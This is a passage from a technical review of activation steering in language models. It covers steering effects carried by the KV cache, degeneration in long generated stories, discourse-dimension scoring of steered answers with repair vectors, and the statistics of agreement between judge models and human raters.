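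### Steering that stays in the cache

Earlier steering can affect later turns through the generated text, which becomes part of the next input, and through the cache. The program running a model usually stores the keys and values that the attention heads computed for each earlier token, to avoid computing them again at every step. If the model was steered when it processed those tokens, the stored keys and values in later layers contain the effects of the steering, which remain even if the vector is switched off before the next turn.

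*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) steers a model by changing the cached keys and values once, then lets it write without further intervention, so the cache alone can carry a steering effect. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, treats this effect as contamination. To keep it out of a comparison between steering in ordinary chat and steering in models that use tools over several steps, Pinto had the program reprocess the whole transcript at every turn.

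Results from Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering earlier tokens can matter a lot. The fixed-vector scores given earlier come from steering all tokens. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer tokens, Llama's honesty score fell from 75 to 38 and its compassion score from 78 to 62, while the coherence of the compassionate answers rose from 87 to 93. Prompt tokens can influence the answer only through their keys and values, which is also how a steered turn would affect the next one. The effect may be unusually large here because the prompt contained the malicious instructions that the vector had to counteract.

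To separate the two routes, a researcher could steer a model for a few turns, switch the steering off and continue the conversation twice. One run would keep the cache, and the other would process the same words again without steering. Any difference in coherence would come from the cache. The multi-turn experiments above can't show this difference, because they steered all tokens, including the earlier conversation.

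### Very long stories

Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, describe an art installation based on *Typhoon*, Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamer in a violent storm. They gave Llama-3.2-3B the opening paragraph and let it continue from its own output, about 150 tokens at a time, for up to 8,464 passages. An artist had rated each of the novella's 529 paragraphs for calm or storm, and the generated story was supposed to follow the same pattern.

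The study compared four ways of generating the story. The first used no steering, and the second described the required weather in the prompt. The third, constant steering ("static" in the paper), used the single setting that best suited the required level. The fourth, adaptive steering, produced several candidates at different settings and kept the one whose activations came closest to that level. A judge model checked each passage from the 529-passage runs for signs of breakdown.

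| Method | Passages flagged as degenerate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50% |
| Prompting | 44% |
| Constant steering | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 58% |

Half the passages were broken without steering, so steering raised the share by 8 or 15 percentage points, to 58% or 65%. Prompting is not quite a fair baseline, because it controlled the weather poorly. When the artist rated a sample of passages without their context, the ratings correlated with the intended level at 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting.

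The kind of damage also differed between methods. With all four, the text often left the story's world, for example by moving to a landscape with twin moons or a trek through deep snow. Jumbled and repetitive language increased most under constant steering. The model broke off to apologise, refuse or offer help as an assistant almost only when it was steered.

The judge saw one passage at a time, along with a description of the ship and its crew, so it could catch an error within a passage, such as twin moons, but not a contradiction between passages, such as a captain who drowns in one and gives orders in the next. Counting character names is a simple check that covers the whole story. In ten runs with adaptive steering, 96% of character mentions were of characters from Conrad's book when the system prompt listed the cast and set rules for the writing. Without the list and the rules, the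 share was 27.5%, and the most common outside character was Marlow, who narrates several of Conrad's other books.

Wei and colleagues also tried to steer the model away from broken text. Strong steering worked well according to a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, but not according to the judge. When the preceding text was already damaged, the judge rated 83% of unsteered continuations as clean, compared with 78% at the weakest steering setting and 10% at the strongest. A strong vector can apparently produce activations that the probe classifies as healthy while the text gets worse. Using the probe only to reject bad passages worked better. In runs with the longest context, this reduced the share of degenerate passages by a factor of two to three, although the story then followed the intended weather less closely.

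### Why the baseline must be equally long

Broken text tends to lead to more broken text, even without steering. In the Typhoon study, 82% of continuations were clean when the ten preceding passages were all clean, compared with 28% when all ten were degenerate.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each passage in a long text depends only on the one before, with the same two probabilities throughout. If the story starts with a clean passage, the second has an 82% chance of being clean. The chance for the third is 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.28, or 72%, and for the fourth it is 67%. In the long run it settles at 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18), or 61%. A researcher who compared the fourth passage of a steered story with the second passage of an unsteered one would wrongly attribute to steering a 15-point drop that occurs without it.

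Unsteered answers show what is normal for the model, which is not necessarily good writing. When Wei and colleagues trained a probe using only clean generated passages as examples of good text, it classified 70% of paragraphs from Conrad's novella as degenerate. They had to add the novella to the training examples to correct this.

Steered and unsteered answers are hard to compare at equal length when steering changes the length. Strong compassion steering nearly triples the length of Llama's answers, so most of a steered answer has no unsteered text to compare it with. Cutting the steered answers to the unsteered length would make the comparison fair, but it would discard the later text, where drift is most likely. The alternative is to prompt the unsteered model for an equally long answer and compare the two position by position.

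## Comparing steered and unsteered answers dimension by dimension

Most measures of steering damage test for a problem the researcher chose in advance. Adarsh and colleagues instead had a judge model compare steered answers with unsteered ones and name what had changed. From its replies they derived 15 text properties, which they call discourse dimensions, and scored each separately. Their most consistent finding is that steering makes answers more ambiguous and more self-contradictory. Ambiguity and self-contradiction are also two of the dimensions where their check against human judgement is hardest to interpret.

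### From 1,028 candidate differences to 15 dimensions

The study uses 8,284 questions from 11 datasets, one for each behaviour. In one dataset, the model chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and in another it answers whether it would say things like "I frequently break rules". The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour, at four strengths towards the behaviour and four away from it. They chose the layer where changing α most affected the model's preference between the two possible answers.

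They arrived at the dimensions in four steps:

1. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared 288 steered answers with their unsteered counterparts and named the differences. This gave 1,028 candidates, many of them duplicates.
2. One person merged similar candidates and dropped the less frequent ones, which left 26 dimensions.
3. The judge scored both answers in each pair on every dimension, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strongly present), and gave evidence and reasons for each score.
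4. A person scored 120 of the pairs in the same way. The researchers kept a dimension if the person and the judge agreed well enough on which answer had more of it.

For 23 of the 26 dimensions, the researchers required a weighted kappa of at least 0.41, the conventional threshold for moderate agreement. Twelve passed, with a mean kappa of 0.48. The other three of the 26 (ambiguity, contradiction and metaphors) were too rare for kappa to be reliable, so the researchers used a different statistic and kept all three. The rejected dimensions include hedging (0.34) and "prioritization" (0.20), which is how much the order of a text conveys emphasis.

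### Which dimensions measure coherence

Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023), in *CoheSentia*, had people rate the coherence of 500 stories written by GPT-3. They based the possible reasons for a low rating on three conditions from the linguist Reinhart. Cohesion, in Reinhart's broad sense, requires sentences to connect through a shared reference or a discourse relation. Consistency requires that the sentences can all be true in the same world. Relevance requires them to fit the topic and context, and draws on the philosopher Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which include avoiding ambiguity and being brief.

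By these conditions, only three of the 15 dimensions directly concern coherence. The table shows how well the judge and the human agreed on each dimension. Figures with an asterisk use the statistic for rare dimensions and cannot be compared with the others.

| Group | Dimensions and agreement |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Contradiction (0.88*), ambiguity (0.88*), repetition (0.44) |
| Support and explanation | Claims supported by evidence (0.54), reasoning depth (0.49), contextualisation (0.42) |
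| Style and stance | Personalisation (0.58), self-reference (0.55), alternative options (0.54), openness to other views (0.52), evaluative language (0.49), formality (0.43), emotional tone (0.41), technical terms (0.41), metaphors (0.86*) |

The middle group is the hardest to classify. Contextualisation means guiding the reader on how to interpret the text. In one example, the unsteered Qwen chose between two holidays and explained the trade-off, while the steered model stated its preference in a single sentence. The contextualisation score fell from 2 to 0, but the short answer is still coherent. Losing context or reasoning makes an answer less helpful, but it damages coherence only if the reader can no longer see how the remaining parts connect.

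None of the 15 dimensions measures whether neighbouring sentences connect or whether the answer addresses the question. If an answer's sentences were in the wrong order, most of its scores would stay about the same. This gap is serious because cohesion problems were the most common reason Maimon and Tsarfaty's raters gave for incoherence in GPT-3 stories. The number of cohesion problems in a story correlated at −0.81 with its coherence score, compared with −0.63 for inconsistencies and −0.44 for irrelevant sentences. Steered answers may fail in different ways from these stories, but the 15 dimensions can't show whether they do.

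### Testing for a change

Adarsh and colleagues tested each change with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the differences within pairs. Suppose that in ten pairs, steering raises the contradiction score by 2 once, raises it by 1 three times, lowers it by 1 once and leaves it unchanged five times. The usual version of the test drops the unchanged pairs and ranks the rest by the size of the change. The four changes of 1 share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5, and the change of 2 gets rank 5. The ranks of the increases total 12.5, and the one decrease has a rank of 2.5.

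If steering had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur 31% of the time, so ten such pairs prove very little. With hundreds of pairs in the same proportions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Large samples can therefore make even small changes statistically significant, which is why the researchers also report an effect size, the rank-biserial correlation. It is the difference between the two sums of ranks divided by their total, here (12.5 − 2.5)/15 = 0.67. A value of 1 means that every change was a rise, and 0 means that rises and falls balance. (The paper subtracts the steered score from the unsteered one, so its signs are the other way round.)

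The researchers ran 495 tests, one for each combination of model, dataset and dimension. Each test gave a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if steering had no effect. Even if steering changed nothing, about 25 tests would be significant at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to each model's 165 tests. It sorts the tests from smallest to largest p-value and compares the k-th p-value with 0.05 × k/165. The last test below its limit counts as significant, and so does every test before it. Under fairly mild conditions, no more than 5% of the significant results should be false alarms on average.

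After this correction, 424 of the 495 tests (86%) were significant. Ambiguity rose in 94% of its tests, contradiction in 91%, metaphors in 76% and repetition in 61%, with Qwen and Gemma responsible for most of the repetition. The other dimensions were less consistent:

- Formality fell in 46% of tests and rose in 30%.
- The use of evidence fell in 49% and rose in 33%.
- Reasoning depth and contextualisation tended to rise in Qwen but fall in Llama and Gemma.

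Each test combines answers steered towards a behaviour with answers steered away from it, so a change that reverses when the vector reverses would tend to cancel out. Yang and colleagues found changes like this. Weak steering improved scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. The rises in ambiguity and contradiction remained when the answers were combined and appeared across 11 very different behaviours, so they are probably a general effect of steering.

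### How large the changes are

The mean effect sizes were about 0.80 for ambiguity, 0.75 for contradiction and 0.37 for metaphors. They measure how consistently the scores moved in one direction, not how many answers changed. Suppose that 1% of unsteered answers and 9% of steered ones contain a contradiction, that these occur independently, and that every contradiction gets the same score. Only the steered answer would contradict itself in 8.9% of pairs, and only the unsteered one in 0.9%. The effect size would be 0.81, although over 90% of steered answers contain no contradiction. The ninefold increase would still be a bad result. Similarly, "ambiguity rose in 94% of tests" does not mean that 94% of answers became ambiguous.

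The type of question may also have encouraged contradictions. In one example, a user wants help planning to kick a friend's ex-boyfriend for money. The steered Qwen agrees to help, then adds a note that its response "is not appropriate or ethical". Adarsh and colleagues present this as an example of more technical vocabulary, because the note mentions extortion and criminal charges, but the note also contradicts the offer to help. The vector apparently pushed the model towards one option while its safety training still pushed it towards the other. Steering may cause fewer such conflicts on harmless questions, such as how to oil a bicycle chain.

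The highest correlation between any dimension's score and perplexity was 0.38, for contextualisation in Qwen. Perplexity is therefore a poor substitute for these scores. But errors by the judge would also lower the correlations, so the low correlations are not evidence that the scores are accurate.

### How far the judge's scores can be trusted

The statistic for the rare dimensions is PABAK, or prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa. For a yes-or-no judgement, it is twice the share of cases on which two raters agree, minus one. The paper gives a mean of 0.90 for the three dimensions, although the separate values in its appendix (0.88, 0.88 and 0.86) average 0.87. Fewer than 15% of the pairs had a non-zero score on either answer, so two raters who almost always see no difference will agree most of the time. Either figure is therefore less impressive than it looks next to the mean kappa of 0.48.

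Suppose the judge and the human each see a rise in contradiction in 6 of the 120 pairs, but only 2 of those pairs are the same. They agree on 112 pairs, which gives a PABAK of 0.87. Kappa is only 0.30, and the judge has missed four of the six contradictions that the human found. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* (Chen, Faris and colleagues, 2009) reports real cases of high PABAK with low kappa, from a comparison of the conditions coded in hospital discharge records with a thorough review of the patients' charts. For weight loss, PABAK was 0.93 and kappa was 0.19.

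Kappa can be low for rare properties even when raters agree on most cases, so it would not have settled this either. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' eyes but had a kappa of 0.18, because they classed nearly all the eyes as acceptable for breeding. If the same number of agreements had been split evenly between the two verdicts, kappa would have been 0.77. Adarsh and colleagues had good reason to avoid kappa here, but readers also need to know how often the judge and the human found a contradiction in the same pair. A sample in which the judge had found contradictions in about half the pairs would show this much better than 120 pairs with hardly any contradictions.

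For the other 12 dimensions, moderate agreement is less of a problem if the judge's errors are random, because random errors would mostly hide a real change rather than create a consistent one across thousands of answers. A systematic bias could create a false change, for example if the judge tended to call any odd phrasing ambiguous. With a single human annotator, it is also impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judge and how much from that person's habits. Technical terms and emotional tone only just passed at 0.41, while the use of examples failed at 0.39, so a second annotator would probably have changed which dimensions passed.

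Length is another possible source of bias. For the dimensions that the researchers later tried to repair, the judge's scores correlated with word count at up to about 0.6. Longer answers have more room for reasons and context, so some of the differences between Qwen and the other models may reflect how steering changed the length of their answers.

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, controlled for length when they studied the side effects of prompts. They told the model to use roughly as many words as in its neutral answers, and they randomised the order in which the judge saw the two texts. Adarsh and colleagues report neither precaution.

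Prompts alone also changed styles that nobody had requested. Cho and colleagues prompted eight models to adopt styles such as friendly, expert or polite, and had a judge compare the answers with neutral ones on 13 styles. If requesting one style had no effect on another, the prompted answers should win half the comparisons on that other style. On average, the win rate differed from 50% by at least 10 percentage points for 59.1% of the pairs of requested and unrequested styles. In everyday conversation, a request to be friendly made six of the eight models seem less professional. A fall in formality under steering may therefore come from the requested behaviour, and Adarsh and colleagues had no prompted control to rule this out.

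They also did not test random vectors, such as those that Yang and colleagues made by shuffling the training examples, so adding any vector of the same size might have caused the contradictions. They tested only one steering method, and contradictions may be less common with better ones. Yang and colleagues found that, for the same effect on the target, difference-of-means vectors and other methods without training generally cause more side effects than methods that learn the intervention.

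### Repairing a change with a second vector

Separate scores make it possible to target a specific problem. Adarsh and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector for each dimension, usually from unsteered answers that scored 2 and unsteered answers that scored 0. They then added it during generation, together with the original steering vector:

h ← h + αv_b + s·k·|α|·v_d

Here v_b is the behaviour vector and v_d is the dimension vector. The sign s is +1 to restore a lost property and −1 to remove an unwanted one. The constant k sets the strength of the repair, and the formula multiplies it by |α| so that stronger steering gets a stronger repair.

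The researchers compared this method with two variants. One adds v_d at a different layer. The other first removes the part of v_d that points along v_b, so that the repair interferes less with the behaviour. For example, if v_b is (2, −1) and v_d is (3, 1), removing the overlapping part, (2, −1), leaves (1, 2), which is at a right angle to v_b. All three versions worked about equally well. This makes sense because the behaviour and dimension vectors were already almost at right angles in the middle layers, where the researchers intervened.

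They tried to repair six dimensions, using only answers that steering had moved from one end of the scale to the other. Overall, the repair returned the score to its unsteered level in 78% of cases.

| Dimension | Score restored |
|---|---|
| Evaluative language | 93% |
| Technical terms | 86% |
| Formality | 83% |
| Reasoning depth | 80% |
| Contextualisation | 79% |
| Repetition | 48% |

Removing a property was easier than restoring it, especially for reasoning depth (96% against 63%). Repetition, the only one of the six properties directly related to coherence, had the lowest success rate. Unsteered models rarely repeat themselves, so the researchers had to build the repetition vector from steered answers, and it may also encode some of the steered behaviours.

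Even the 48% overstates how well the repairs worked, because a repair counted as a success whenever it restored the unsteered score, including when the unsteered answer was the repetitive one. More than a third of the attempts on repetition aimed to make the text repetitive again. Going by the results for each model, attempts to remove repetition worked about 45% of the time overall and only 29% of the time in Gemma.

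The 78% is also a best case. For each answer, the researchers tried up to seven to nine non-zero values of k, depending on the model, in increasing order until the judge gave the desired score. The overall figure uses the best of the three methods for each model, dimension and direction. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of seven attempts would succeed 79% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the gap between evaluative language and repetition shows that the results aren't just luck. But someone using the method would have to choose one value of k in advance, without knowing which answers need a repair.

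The model still preferred the same one of the two options, and so kept the steered behaviour, in about 93% of the successful repairs, or about 73% of all attempts. The clear exception was restoring formality in Qwen, which kept the preference in only 61% of cases. On average, the models also responded a little less strongly to the behaviour vector, at 86–89% of the previous level. Cho and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with style prompts, where correcting the side effects commonly weakened the requested style.

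The researchers also read 484 of the successfully repaired answers. They found no defects in 74%, repetition in 16% and nonsense in 4%. Smaller numbers were ungrammatical, self-contradictory or off topic. If this sample is representative, about 58% of all attempts restored the score and produced text without defects. The paper doesn't give the same counts for steered answers before the repair, so it is unclear how many of the defects the second vector caused.

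A repaired answer can also score well despite having a new problem. In one example, the steered Llama chose $10 today over $100 in a month and then repeated nearly the same sentence several times. The repaired answer chose the $10 once, then continued, "I'm a helpful assistant, and I'm available 24/7." The repetition score is back to 0, but the second sentence has no clear connection to the first, and none of the 15 dimensions measures that.

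## How far judge models and human raters agree

Most of the coherence scores in this report come from judge models, so their usefulness depends on whether people would give similar scores. Researchers check this by comparing a judge with a second judge or with human raters. They usually report an agreement coefficient, which is 1 when the raters match perfectly. Different coefficients can give very different values for the same ratings, and all of them depend on which texts the researchers chose.

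### What the coefficients measure

Suppose two raters score five steered answers for coherence on a scale of 1 to 10. Rater A gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rater B gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Both rank the answers in the same order, but B scores each one two points higher.

Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters give the same score with how often they would do so by chance:

κ = (P(observed) − P(chance)) / (1 − P(chance))

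A and B never give the same score. If each one's five scores were shuffled at random, 12% would match on average, so kappa is −0.12/0.88, or −0.14. This version of kappa treats all disagreements alike, while linear weighted kappa takes their size into account. A and B differ by 2 points on average, and shuffled scores would differ by 2.32, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 2/2.32, or 0.14.

Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement, but it works with any number of raters and with missing scores:

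α = 1 − D(observed) / D(expected)

For numerical scores, D(observed) is the average squared difference between two scores for the same text, which is 4 here. D(expected) is the average squared difference between any two of the ten scores, which is 6.67. Alpha is therefore 0.40.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between the texts:

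ICC = V(texts) / (V(texts) + V(error))

One version of the intraclass correlation measures consistency and ignores a constant difference between raters, while another measures absolute agreement and counts that difference as error. In the example, the variance between texts is 2.5, the variance between raters is 2, and there is no other error. The consistency version is therefore 2.5/2.5 = 1, and the absolute version is 2.5/(2.5 + 2) ≈ 0.56.

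| Coefficient | Value for raters A and B |
|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.56 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.14 |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.14 |

Which value matters depends on what the scores are for. A researcher who only wants to rank the five answers can use either rater, but one who discards every answer scoring below 4 will keep two answers with rater A and four with rater B.

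### Judges that agree on the order but not the level

Jafari and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash score text from 72 combinations of concept, vector, steering method and model. The intraclass correlation between the two judges was 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.86, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.23. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini's scores averaged 0.40 and GPT-4o-mini's 0.22.

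The paper describes its intraclass correlation as absolute agreement, but the value measures consistency. It also reports F = 8.02, the ratio of the variation between conditions to the remaining error. For two raters, the consistency version equals (F − 1)/(F + 1), which gives 0.78. The reported correlation therefore leaves out the difference in the raters' average scores that made alpha so low.

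When the researchers rescaled each judge's scores to the same mean and spread, alpha rose to 0.85. This isn't new evidence of agreement, because with two raters, alpha on rescaled scores is practically the same as their correlation, which was 0.84. The judges ordered the conditions similarly, but a rule that keeps everything above 0.3 would reject a condition with GPT-4o-mini's average score and accept one with Gemini's average score.

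A cut-off set relative to the unsteered baseline, like the 90% rule of Herbster and colleagues, reduces this problem. If one judge's scores are always 1.8 times the other's, both will pass the same texts. If one judge always scores 20 points lower, the rule is slightly stricter with the lower-scoring judge, allowing a drop of 7.5 points from a baseline of 75 compared with 9.5 from a baseline of 95.

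A difference in level does more harm when it varies between steering methods. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 to score steering success and text quality. The table shows how far the three judges agreed on text from Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Alpha | ICC, consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained change to the weights (LoRA) | 0.83 | 0.85 |
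| Difference-of-means vector | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Prompting | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Main direction of variation in the activations (PCA) | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers (DPO) | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| All methods pooled | 0.81 | 0.81 |

For prompting and DPO, alpha is well below the consistency figure, which suggests that some judges scored higher overall than others. One judge did give higher scores than the rest, particularly to text from these two methods. Prompting is the best available control for steering damage, so a judge that scores prompted text too high will make steering look worse by comparison, even if it ranks the answers within each method correctly.

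Using several judges reduces random error. For another experiment in *MetaSteer*, six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families rated steering behaviour for 150 concepts. The absolute intraclass correlation was 0.40 for a single rater and 0.80 for the average of all six. This is what the standard formula for averaging k raters, each with reliability r, predicts:

r(average) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r) = 6 × 0.396 / (1 + 5 × 0.396) = 0.80

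But averaging removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge. If all six judges give angry text lower scores because it is unpleasant, the average will be lower too, and this shared bias will raise the agreement coefficient.

### Human checks on steered text

Only human ratings can show whether the judges share such a bias. Macocco and colleagues ran the largest human check of steered text described here. They drew 1,200 texts at random from all their combinations of model, method and concept and divided them among themselves, so each text got one human rating. The raters followed the judge's instructions and did not know which method had produced each text. The table compares their ratings with those of the judge, OLMo2-32B, for 1,188 texts.

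| Score from 0 to 2 | Linear weighted kappa | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of the concept | 0.78 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Following the instruction | 0.46 | 817 | 326 | 45 |

In 176 cases, more than half of the one-point differences in instruction-following scores, the judge gave full marks and the human rater gave 1. Typically the prompt was something like "Explain a belief", and the text explained what a belief is instead of describing a particular one. The judge accepted this as an answer, but the researchers did not. The rubric doesn't settle which reading is right, so part of the low kappa reflects an unclear instruction rather than mistakes by the judge.

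The human raters agreed much better with each other than with the judge, with an average kappa of 0.82. However, this figure comes from only 30 shared texts and averages over all the measures. It doesn't show how well people agreed on fluency alone, so the kappa of 0.62 between judge and human on fluency could be close to the human level or well below it. The fluency score also leaves out coherence, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well judges and humans agree on it.

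The human check in *MetaSteer* included coherence but was small. One postgraduate student, a second-language speaker of English, scored 50 outputs using the same prompt given to GPT-4o-mini. Half were answers to instructions and half were free continuations of "I think". The intraclass correlation was about 0.70, but with only 50 texts the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.53 to 0.82. This is again the consistency version, which does not count it as disagreement if one rater scores consistently higher than the other. In the two printed examples with coherence scores, the judge gave 0.67 and 0.78, and the student gave 0.60 and 0.70. With a single rater, as in the study by Adarsh and colleagues, it is impossible to tell the judge's errors from one person's scoring habits.

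In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) checked Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge of text from four diffusion language models. These models start with masked or scrambled text and refine all positions together over many steps, rather than writing from left to right, and steering can intervene at each step. The judge scored fluency from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers then marked whether they agreed with its scores on 100 texts, chosen to be spread evenly over the four models and the five scores.

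After discussing their disagreements, the two human raters accepted 73% of the judge model's fluency scores, including at least 78% of the scores at the extremes of the scale but only 55% of the 3s. Before the discussion, they had given the same verdict on 66% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.24. Even these modest figures may be too high, because both raters knew the judge's score, and a rater who would have given a 2 may well accept a 3 after seeing it.

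Zhou and colleagues argue that the judge's errors in the middle of the scale matter little, because they use it mainly to exclude very bad text. They require steered text to keep at least half of the baseline's fluency score. The baselines scored between about 2.2 and 3.8, so the cutoff was between 1 and 2, near the bottom of the scale. But they also use the judge to compare methods. On the model LLaDA, for example, single-attribute steering averaged 2.56 for fluency with constant strength and 2.97 with their adaptive method. Averages like these may come largely from texts with middling scores, where people accepted the judge's verdict only about half the time.

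### Ratings of coherence in other kinds of text

Human checks on steered text mostly concern fluency, so the best evidence on coherence comes from other text. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. Its definition of coherence is similar to the one in the first section.

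Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with both groups. The numbers are correlations.

| Comparison | Coherence | Range over all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the experts' average | 0.57 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Judge with the crowd workers' average | 0.03 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Experts' average with crowd workers' average | 0.04 | 0.01–0.07 |
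| One crowd worker with the average of the others | 0.63 | 0.61–0.63 |

The same judge model can agree fairly well with one group of human raters and hardly at all with another. A better judge would not remove this difference. When Narayanan compared Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 with model size, while the correlation with the crowd workers stayed close to zero.

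Each crowd worker's ratings could be predicted quite well from the others', so the workers were not rating at random, but they seem to have responded to something other than the quality of the summary. The article being summarized explained 11–16% of the variance in their ratings, while the system that wrote the summary explained only about 1%, no more than chance. For the experts, the system explained 18–34%. High agreement within a group therefore shows that its members are measuring the same thing, which may not be coherence.

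The experts' alpha over all criteria was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 in a second round, in which each expert could see the others' scores. Some of the rise may come from experts correcting mistakes, and some from experts moving their scores towards each other's. The first-round figure is a better guide to how closely trained readers agree when they judge a text on their own.

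In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested two newer judges on 320 of the same summaries. Agreement (alpha) with the experts' median coherence rating was 0.50 for Gemma 3 and 0.59 for Qwen 3.5. For fluency, alpha was negative, at −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5. The researchers suspect that their rubric caused the negative values, because it required the judges to penalise formatting problems and every summary in the collection is in lower case.

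They take a negative alpha to mean that judges and experts disagree systematically, but alpha can be negative even when both rank the summaries in the same order. If rater B in the example above scored four points higher than A instead of two, alpha would be −0.20 with the order unchanged. A rubric that made the judges deduct points from almost every summary for missing capitals could have had the same effect.

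Their next experiment supports this reading. They trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from the judge's internal activations just before it gave its score. Alpha rose to 0.58 for Gemma and 0.59 for Qwen on fluency, and to 0.68 for both on coherence. The judges' activations evidently contained more information about the quality of the summaries than their scores did. But the classifier had an advantage over an ordinary judge because it had been trained on 1,280 expert ratings, some of them for summaries of the same articles.

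Conversations may be even harder to rate. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, asked three native speakers of Estonian whether each of 100 machine-written customer-support dialogues was coherent. The raters judged 84% to be coherent, but their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency. Typical faults in the dialogues were a customer whose name changed and a situation that made no sense. Barzilay and Lapata's volunteers seemed to agree better about short summaries, but that study used a different coefficient, and the Estonian speakers had to answer yes or no, so they could not rate a dialogue as partly coherent.

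Chung and Freienthal also had GPT-5-mini score dialogues from six models in several languages. In English, the average coherence scores were between 2.98 and 3.00, apparently at the top of the scale, so they could not distinguish good models from slightly worse ones. Chung and Freienthal report that the judge's coherence rankings of the six models were almost unrelated across Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. This finding is doubtful because the paper's average scores put the models in nearly the same order in all three languages, with only neighbouring models changing places.

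### Why obvious gibberish raises the agreement

A steering experiment produces many texts that almost anyone can rate correctly, such as the broken "contentment contentment" or a normal unsteered answer. If a validation sample includes many of these, the judge will appear more reliable than it is on harder texts.

Suppose a judge model and a human rater each decide whether 40 moderately steered answers are coherent enough. Both accept 12 and both reject another 12. Of the other 16, each accepts 8 that the other rejects. They agree on 60% of the answers, and kappa is 0.20. The researcher then adds 30 answers that repeat endlessly, which both reject, and 30 unsteered answers, which both accept.

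| Sample | Answers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate steering only | 40 | 60% | 0.20 |
| With loops and unsteered answers added | 100 | 84% | 0.68 |

By a common convention, a kappa of 0.68 counts as substantial agreement and 0.20 as slight. But the judge is still just as unreliable on the 40 difficult answers.

The intraclass correlation also falls when the texts are more alike. If the variance between texts is 4 and the error variance is 1, the correlation is 0.80. If the variance between texts is only 1 and the error variance is unchanged, it is 0.50. This may partly explain why the judges in *MetaSteer* reached an alpha of 0.81 on the pooled texts but a lower alpha on most of the individual methods. The researchers offer another explanation for the lowest value, which is that text from DPO expresses the concept more subtly.

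However, extreme texts lower kappa if nearly all of them are of one kind, as with the dogs' eyes in the previous section. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the two raters gave the same sentiment verdict on 98% of the texts, but their kappa was −0.01. Either way, kappa depends on the mixture of texts as well as on the raters.

Researchers choose steering strengths in the middle of the range, where judge models and human raters agree least. They don't need a judge to reject a strength that produces only repetitive loops. When they set a minimum coherence score, they often choose a strength that scores just above it, so a small difference in the judge's leniency can change the choice.

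Researchers usually average a judge's scores over many answers, which reduces random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 20 points per answer, averaging 100 answers reduces it to about 2 points. A judge that is unreliable on single answers can therefore still detect a moderate difference between two steering strengths. But averaging doesn't reduce systematic bias, such as a tendency to give longer or ruder text lower scores.

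### A protocol for rating steered answers

For a better check, a researcher could choose the texts by steering strength, taking 60 answers from the unsteered model, 60 from the same model prompted to show the trait, and 60 from each of four strengths, including at least two close to the strength intended for use. Three raters spending two minutes on each of the 360 answers would need 36 hours in total. The raters should see the answers in random order, without the strength, the method or the judge's score. They should not have invented the steering method.

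The raters would score local coherence, global coherence, fluency and relevance separately. The constructed bicycle texts in the first section could serve as training examples, since each fails in a different way. Raters should score relevance last and see the question only then, so that a coherent answer to the wrong question can't lose points twice. For local coherence, they could also mark the first sentence that doesn't follow from the one before, which would directly test entity grids and discourse parsers.

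All raters should work alone at first. If they then discuss their scores, the researcher should report agreement before and after, because the SummEval experts' alpha rose so much once they saw each other's scores. It also helps to calculate how much of the variance in the human ratings steering strength explains, as Narayanan did for summarisation systems. If it explains almost none even though some of the text is plainly broken, the raters are probably judging something other than steering damage.

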